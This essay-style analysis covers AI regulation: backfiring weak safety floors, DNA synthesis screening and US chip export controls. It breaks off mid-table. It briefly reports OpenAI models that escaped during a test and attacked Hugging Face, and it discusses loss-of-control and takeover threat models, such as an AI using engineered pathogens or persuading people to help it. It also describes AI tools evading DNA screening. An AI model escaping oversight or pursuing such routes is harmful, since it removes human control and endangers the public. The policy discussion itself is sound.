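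Letting the companies renegotiate doesn't solve the problem either. In one example, the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist, and the companies then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The generalist gets about 88% of the revenue, the specialist earns nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A specialist seems unlikely to sign that contract, but in simulations the floor could also backfire under other bargaining rules, including one that makes the worse-off company as well off as possible.

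### How a stricter rule can help everyone

The regulator does much better by requiring 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist's finished product. Each company then adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation.

| Required of the generalist | Required of the finished product | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
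| Nothing | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Companies can profit from a rule that only takes options away from them, because the specialist would have a reason to break a voluntary promise to do the same work. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist could add its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, leaving the generalist with 0.125. The generalist expects this, so it doesn't invest 0.5 without the rule.

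Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The regulation works as a commitment device because it prevents the specialist from going back on its word. Together the companies earn 0.125 more than without the rule, so in principle they would pay up to that amount to have it imposed.

This result also holds for any division of the revenue in the simple model. A rule can make the product safer and both companies richer by requiring each to invest slightly more in safety than it otherwise would. When companies also invest in performance, the proof requires that the costs of safety and performance don't affect each other too strongly.

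A strict floor on the specialist alone also doubles safety in the example (third row of the table). The generalist does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. A floor above 2 on the specialist alone would make the product unprofitable, so nobody would build it.

So the regulator has to know how safe products would be without the rule to tell whether a floor of 0.4 on the specialist would help. If customers cared less about safety and the market reached only 0.3 by itself, the floor would raise safety to 0.4. It would lower safety to 0.4 if the market reached 0.5, and change nothing if the market reached 0.8. This sign uncertainty has an identifiable mechanism, and better information about current practice would reduce it. A regulator who can't get that information can still make the rule less likely to backfire by also setting a serious minimum for the generalist.

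### Does this apply to catastrophic risk?

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. This is plausible for medical software, since hospitals have good reason to pay for fewer mistakes, but less so for catastrophes, where most victims would have no dealings with either company. If revenue rose only a tenth as fast with safety, so that *r* was 0.1, the unregulated safety level would be 0.05. The worst possible floor would then lower safety by only about 0.0125, while a floor of 0.1 would double it. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it, so a weak rule could not reduce it.

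However, some work that customers do pay for may also lower catastrophic risk. For example, a business wants an AI agent that follows instructions and stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. If a developer did less to ensure this because its customers had to meet a safety standard, the public could also lose some protection against loss of control.

Current frontier laws also regulate developers, which the game-theory model implies a regulator should not leave out. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois fall on developers, as do the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The warning applies better to proposals that would regulate how people use AI but not the underlying models. Newsom pointed in that direction when he vetoed SB 1047, complaining that the bill ignored the risk of a model's use. Some dangers also involve no specialist. For example, the OpenAI models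 that attacked Hugging Face got out during OpenAI's own test.

A more doubtful assumption is that one company's safety work can replace the other's. Laufer himself notes that a medical software company can't easily find the flaws it inherits from the base model. It would probably be even worse at removing a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen. If the regulator's test missed such flaws, the finished product could pass while its true safety fell even further than in the example. If the test caught them, the specialist's product would fail, and the generalist would have to fix the flaws to sell anything. How much a weak standard lowers safety would therefore depend on the quality of the test, and tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable.

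The companies might also avoid the problem through a side payment. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist loses 0.1475 compared with the unregulated market, while the generalist gains only 0.0125. The specialist could offer the generalist 0.05 to keep investing 0.25, and both would be better off. The model doesn't allow this because the companies can agree only on how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might lead to different results. In practice, though, a small company may not be able to check how much safety work a large developer has done, in which case it couldn't enforce the deal.

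Competition between generalists could also protect the specialist. A rival generalist could win the specialist's business by offering a safer base model, which would save the specialist most of its compliance costs. The model has only one generalist, and competition is left for later research.

Nobody has yet measured this kind of backfiring in real AI companies. The three researchers proved that it can happen under certain conditions, and in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, they warn readers not to treat their results as empirical findings about current policy. Yildirim (2026) explains in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* that the problem comes from regulating only downstream companies, but the headline omits this condition. Even in the worked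 example, three quarters of the safety floors below the unregulated level do no harm.

People also mean different things by "weak". *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026) uses the word for light-touch measures such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and mandatory tests, and concludes that weak regulations are good but strong ones are a lot better. Most of its examples don't set a minimum level of safety for a product, so the theorem neither supports nor refutes that conclusion.

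### When compliance replaces safety work

In the model, the regulated company does more safety work and another company does less. A single company can also do more of what a rule requires and less of everything else. In one of the short fictional scenes that make up the essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a safety researcher worries that a new AI model has abilities nobody has fully explored. The regulator won't approve the model until she fixes a small decline in its ability to recognise people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. She has spent two months looking for the danger and found nothing, so her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job.

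Whether a rule like this lowers safety depends largely on the company's budget. Suppose ten safety researchers do ten units of useful work a year, and a new law moves four of them to compliance work that is a quarter as useful. The team's output falls to seven units, six from the remaining researchers and one from compliance. Hiring three more researchers would restore output to ten, and hiring a fourth would make the company safer than before. The law does harm only if the required work is less useful than the work it displaces and the company doesn't make up the difference.

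A weak safety standard could lower safety inside a frontier developer, so regulating developers directly doesn't prevent this. It could happen even if customers don't pay for safety, as long as the developer does some useful safety work voluntarily.

The essay predicts that misdirected effort will be very common. It cites the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, and how much AI safety researchers disagree about what safety work should look like. That disagreement is a good reason to expect some bad rules, but it could also lead developers to choose the wrong safety work, and they have commercial reasons to neglect that work. MichaelDickens finds it hard to believe that AI companies would do the right thing if left alone, and says their track records are not promising.

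How much other work a law displaces also depends on how much it requires. SB 53 requires safety frameworks that the major developers were already publishing, so it probably takes few researchers away from other projects. A licensing system with hundreds of detailed tests could take away many more, and they could spend years on outdated tests.

Companies may also try to avoid the required work altogether. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a short forum post, predicts that developers will present dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to escape costly certification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which was an update of an older airliner and crashed twice within five months. The EU exempts models that resemble safe ones from independent testing, which creates a similar temptation. However, a commenter replied that flying is still extremely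 safe overall, thanks to regulation. Regulation can therefore prevent many more deaths than it causes, even if a loophole in it leads to a disaster.

Economists have studied this kind of response in detail among drivers, who may drive less carefully when they feel better protected. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that the US government required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, partly because drivers took more risks and partly because people would have bought safer cars anyway. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved the lives of people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

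Later evidence was more favorable to regulation. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use and road deaths across the United States. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that seat belts made people drive more carelessly.

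These studies give no general rule for how much of a safety gain people will cancel out. Even Peltzman found that the car standards left total deaths about the same, which would make them useless overall but not harmful. AI developers could behave worse than drivers, because a careless driver risks his own life while a developer mostly endangers other people. AI catastrophes, unlike road deaths, are too rare for a count of them to show whether a standard is backfiring. A regulator would have to look at indirect signs, such as whether developers cut their safety staff after their customers came under the rule.

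### Why a company might ask for regulation

Laufer and colleagues suggest their result may explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry. A company might accept a costly duty if the law guarantees that others will do their part. In their model, though, the commitment is between a developer and the company that builds on its work. OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 would have applied new duties to its competitors, so a model of rival developers fits that case better.

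Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have built a game-theory model of companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes the model. A company can't spend the same resources on both speed and safety. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. But if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A law with real penalties could make that commitment credible.

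A less flattering explanation is that regulation keeps competitors out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead. OpenAI had already strengthened its security, which it said took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. A company that has already done this gains if the law makes its competitors do the same, whether or not it also wants a safer industry.

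The essay on extinction risk includes imagined scenes of where this could lead. In one, a law bans large training runs without a licence, which makes the useful open models illegal. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few big companies, whose profits double. In another, a small group can't get permission for a harmless experiment on how AI models work internally, while large developers and defence contractors easily get approval for huge training runs because the procedures suit companies with a long relationship with the government. If real regulators behaved like this, they would hold back safety research more than the development of dangerous models.

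OpenAI's request is consistent with both explanations, but the details of a rule can show which purpose it serves better. A commitment has to bind the company that asks for it and its closest rivals, while a barrier has to impose costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a stronger version would mostly affect OpenAI's large competitors and spare start-ups until they grew. A licence required of every developer would be a much better barrier.

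A barrier to entry might even reduce catastrophic risk. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter the race, so keeping some firms out makes the race slower and safer. The public would face higher prices, and a few companies would hold more power, which could be dangerous in itself. But the fact that companies profit from a rule is poor evidence that it is bad for safety. In the worked example, the rule that doubles safety also raises both companies' profits by a third.

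## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The laws and bills described so far try to change how companies build, test or sell AI models. A government can also regulate the physical steps an attacker has to take. Someone who plans a biological attack with an AI model's help still needs the biological material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's specification. A supplier can check an order in the same way whether the plan came from an American model, a Chinese one, a free download or a textbook, so the regulator doesn't have to know which AI models are dangerous.

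AI has made screening more urgent. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and leaders of synthetic DNA companies in signing an open letter that asked for compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The letter warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors will erode (quoted by Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

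### What suppliers check

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his DNA company screens orders. The company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed that they could produce poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later, a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order 78 of the roughly 185,000 units of smallpox DNA to a house in London. Five suppliers then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 with a common screening protocol, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein,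 Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Its members now include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI. By 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

Gammack calls this "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that disadvantage. Since the large suppliers already screen, it would mostly affect the others, but it would also keep the large ones from stopping later.

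### Who has to screen

| Measure | Who must screen | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers selling to buyers with federal life-science funding | Issued in November, in full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Suppliers in general | Before Congress |
| UK guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

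The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, to replace a framework from 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

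This policy avoids some weaknesses of the AI laws in California and Illinois. A federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will test the screening software and try to get past the suppliers' checks. These tests are closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat than to the Illinois system. Flagged orders go directly to authorities such as the FBI even if nobody has died, whereas SB 53 mostly applies after harm has occurred. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. However, NIST can do the testing only if it has the money, and a later president can revise the policy.

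The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen them all, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

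Congress could close this gap. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the commerce secretary require gene suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in 2027.

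The EU's proposal goes further than current American policy because it would apply no matter who funds the buyer. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Many other countries have no comparable rules. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of regulated pathogens and toxins but hasn't told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

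An American law could still have effects abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They also estimate that a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. This assumes that those suppliers would also screen orders from other countries, which an American law might not require.

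### Can the software keep up with AI?

Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI tools for designing proteins can produce a sequence that looks quite different but may do the same thing. In Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, says he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether such tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software missed them, and found that the tools could.

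Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available AI tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the sequences through four screening tools. They did this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins. The existing screening tools couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The researchers then worked with suppliers on updates, which greatly improved detection, according to the summary on Eric Horvitz's website, *The Paraphrase Project*. On average, the updated tools caught about 97% of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work.

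The missed 3% doesn't mean that an attacker would succeed 3% of the time. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the proteins that got through might be impossible to make in useful amounts. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

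In July 2026 much the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested the software on short pieces of 5,505 of the redesigned proteins. Two of the four updated tools detected them robustly even in pieces of 50 nucleotides, the length at which the new American policy starts to apply. The other two improved after further upgrades, but performance still varied between tools. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so independent tests by NIST would be valuable.

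Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated software works against widely used AI design tools, but warn that it would fail if future tools could design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does might solve this, but none was ready for suppliers to use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for perhaps many years, but that progress in protein design will gradually weaken it.

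A screening law needs regular updates because a fixed list of dangerous sequences could become obsolete, as a fixed compute threshold does. But regulators have an advantage they lack with frontier models, because they can run a known set of dangerous sequences through the screening software, count how many it misses, and repeat the test after an update.

### What screening doesn't stop

Some of the frankest doubts about screening come from its supporters. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to make screening universal. They now think that checking only gene-length orders is not enough, and that more capable AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate until someone updates them. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust than they had hoped.

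Their targets for 2030 show what even a successful programme would leave open. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and each of those has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order. A buyer who picks one supplier at random then has a 72% chance of meeting a refusal:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

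If the buyer tries three suppliers, the chance that all three refuse is only 0.72³, or about 37%, but the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.28³, or about 98%. Refusals alone would therefore protect the public rather poorly, but they could protect it well if suppliers promptly reported them to the police. This is a strong argument for the reporting duty in the new American policy. The calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers screen, so Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which ones might let an order through. A public list of failed screening tests could help an attacker, whereas almost everything collected under an AI transparency law can be published.

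Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside a laboratory, so their users could bypass suppliers. The new policy requires machines bought with federal life-science money to run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule again doesn't cover private buyers. Monrad and colleagues consider these machines essential to their plan, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

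An attacker may not need synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues cite biosecurity experts who point out that there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen, and that ordering short pieces of DNA is only the first step of a complicated process. Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks such as the Hugging Face breach.

### The argument for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for measures of this kind. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Others expect systems far more capable than people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policymakers can settle this dispute by estimating probabilities, because nobody has a sound basis for the estimates. They recommend policies that are useful whichever side is right.

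They prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict who has powerful AI. Nonproliferation protects the public only until somebody steals a dangerous model, releases one or trains a new one, which gets easier every year as training costs fall. It also concentrates power in the companies allowed to have the technology. A defence at a later step in an attack, such as screening DNA orders, would still work after a dangerous model had spread.

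DNA screening fits this argument well because its designers need not predict how AI will develop. Screening guards against trained biologists who need no help from AI, and it becomes more valuable if AI helps attackers a great deal, since more people will then be able to plan an attack. Screening tries to prevent an attack, while vaccines and disease surveillance limit the damage afterwards, but it still limits the damage that a failure of AI safeguards can cause.

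The argument also supports some rules for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers because these help governments learn more about the risks. They object to drastic restrictions that would help only if one view of the future is correct and would otherwise do harm.

### When resilience may come too late

Defences in the physical world take a long time to build. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen orders. The current policy won't be in full force until almost 21 years after that recommendation, and even then it won't cover private buyers. If a very capable AI system arrived within a few years, most of the defences against it would have to exist already or be much quicker to build than DNA screening.

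A capable AI system could also look for whichever route nobody had guarded. Suppose there are ten separate ways to cause a catastrophe, and each has a defence with a 90% chance of holding. If the defences fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A criminal with the skills for only one kind of attack faces a single defence, which has a 90% chance of holding. Resilience therefore works much better against human misuse than against an AI system that can try every route at once. A safeguard that kept such a system under control would protect against all ten, which is the main reason to want rules for developers as well.

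Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends resilience even for that situation. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and looks for ways to move incidents out of the second group. One way is to regulate dual-use technologies, which have peaceful and dangerous uses. Many scenarios in which an AI system overpowers humanity involve an engineered pathogen, so rules that monitor bioengineering equipment could take that option away from the system.

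The system might then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it, which could fail or reveal its plans. The same rules would hinder terrorists, so they would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped. Gruetzemacher thinks these rules would be harder to pass than purely technical measures such as manual shut-off controls at power plants, and the history of DNA screening suggests he is right.

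This is a good answer to the claim that resilience is useless against a very capable system, but it doesn't show that resilience would be enough. The answer depends on the remaining routes being harder for the system, and people may not recognise all the routes open to a system more capable than they are.

### How screening compares with rules for models

A rule has to meet four conditions to reduce risk, and the one that screening meets best is changing conduct. Suppliers can understand what the law requires, and officials can check whether they comply by placing test orders. Compliance with a screening rule is much easier to judge than compliance with SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care.

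Screening DNA orders is more likely to lower the risk than a required test of an AI model, because a supplier that refuses a dangerous order withholds something the attacker needs. Nobody can say how large the benefit is, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many screening prevents.

Screening applies no matter which AI model an attacker uses, including secret and foreign models that no American or European law for developers can cover. But it applies only to attacks that involve synthetic DNA, and the American rules so far cover only some buyers.

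The main weakness of screening is that people can adapt to it. Attackers can look for another supplier, machine or source, and AI design tools will keep improving. This could cancel much of the gain, but an attacker whom one supplier turns away is usually no better off than if nobody had screened. Screening also gives AI developers no reason to race, since it doesn't slow any of them down.

Screening could still hold up vaccine research through delays and false alarms, and the cost of compliance could favour large suppliers over small ones. *Closing the implementation gap* says a Geneva-based biosecurity organisation already provides free screening software, which should reduce that cost. A more serious danger is that legislators might accept screening as a substitute for rules on AI models, leaving cyberattacks and loss of control unaddressed. AI companies have a reason to prefer a law that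 binds DNA suppliers instead of themselves, although OpenAI has also asked California for stricter rules on developers.

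## Limits on selling AI chips to China

AI chips, like synthetic DNA, are physical goods that a government can restrict without judging any AI model. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful chips to China. This is the most forceful AI measure with several years of results. Officials need to know a chip's processing power, which they can check. But the effect on risk depends on how China and the leading AI developers respond, which is much harder to predict.

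### Four years of rules and reversals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the second round covered weaker chips and more of the equipment for making them, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing shipments through third parties. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, developed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits.

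US policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled the export of model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. In April, BIS had also begun to require a licence for the H20, of which China had already imported almost $18 billion worth. BIS lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

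In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200, which is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January BIS began considering applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, and the US government would collect a 25% tariff.

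Few of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have reached mainland China. By mid-May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but none had been delivered, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia has not disclosed how many H200s it sold.

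The latest rule, issued on 19 November, covers rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS now requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

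### What the controls are for

The stated aim of the limits in 2022 was to slow China's military modernisation. That is different from reducing catastrophic risk, since a country can win an arms race and still lose control of its own AI systems.

Chip controls might reduce catastrophic risk in two other ways. They might delay the spread of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, to unsupervised developers and users. They might also let the leading developers be more careful, because companies whose rivals are far behind can spend longer on testing. A delay in China is enough for the first benefit, but the second also requires the leading developers to slow down.

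Both arguments start from the premise that with fewer chips, Chinese companies train and run less AI, so their models fall further behind. The second argument also requires that the larger gap ease the pressure on American developers to hurry.

### Has China had fewer chips?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and says it had fallen over time. This figure leaves out smuggled chips.

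Smuggling is hard to measure, but Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, where one equivalent is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, and gave about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

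The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and officials detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. Customs records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Period |
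|---|---|---|
| Chips China bought legally or made | About 1.2 million | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies could rent | 670,000 to about 9 million | 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Nvidia's production | 23 million | 2026 |

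On these figures, about a third of the chips in China were smuggled in. Even counting those, China had less than a tenth of the world's total. Prices also give good evidence that the controls made chips scarce there. In one case, smuggled chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for about $103 million. Buyers wouldn't have paid about twice the price if they could have ordered the chips from Nvidia.

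Renting may matter more than smuggling. The range in the table, from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, is wide because cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers use. At the lower end, renting adds about a third to the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. At the upper end, Chinese companies could have had nearly five times as much computing power abroad as at home, and the limits on sales would have mattered little. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies.

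The November rule may close much of this gap, though it exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is even roughly right, the chips available for rent were a large gap in the controls.

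### Could China make its own?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is much less powerful. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to a chip's processor. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, without which its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will produce in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

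*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is much more optimistic about China. It reports that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million to $4.73 billion in nine quarters, and expects China to be independent in them by 2027 or 2028. That is more than threefold growth a year, but revenue is a poor measure of catching up because it can rise quickly from a small base, especially when customers can't buy from the market leader. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

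Controls on chipmaking equipment also seem to matter more than controls on finished chips. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so its main chip factory can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan. Neither selling China more Nvidia chips nor refusing to sell them would help it overcome that limit quickly.

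### Fewer chips and weaker models

Chinese developers appear to train their models with less computation than American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for a Qwen3 reasoning model released in July 2025. xAI used perhaps 100 times as many for Grok 4, released the same month, and OpenAI used perhaps 14 times as many for GPT-5, released in August. Epoch AI marks both American figures as speculative.

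The differences in ability were much smaller. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the Qwen3 model scored 145, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. The gap between the first two could be measurement error. Having a small fraction of the chips therefore doesn't have to mean being equally far behind in ability. Developers with few chips may use them more efficiently, and they may also train on the answers of stronger American models, which is called distillation.

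Shortages have slowed some work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its AI on Western hardware. It also said Chinese companies had adapted, for example by processing many requests together.

According to Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight, or downloadable, models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the two categories aren't the same.

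*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

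Other tests show different gaps between Chinese and American models. AISI and its American counterpart later tested how well Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, which suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models. A percentage gap in test scores can't be converted into a lag in months, and a small one may hide a large difference on the hardest tasks.

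### One lag, three explanations

To judge the controls from this gap, we would need to know how large it would have been without them. Otherwise, supporters can point out that China is still months behind, while critics can use the same gap to argue that it is only months behind. Suppose the lag with controls is seven months. This table gives invented figures for the lag without them, each compatible with what we see.

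| | Lag without controls | Lag with controls | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls work | 3 months | 7 months | 4 months longer |
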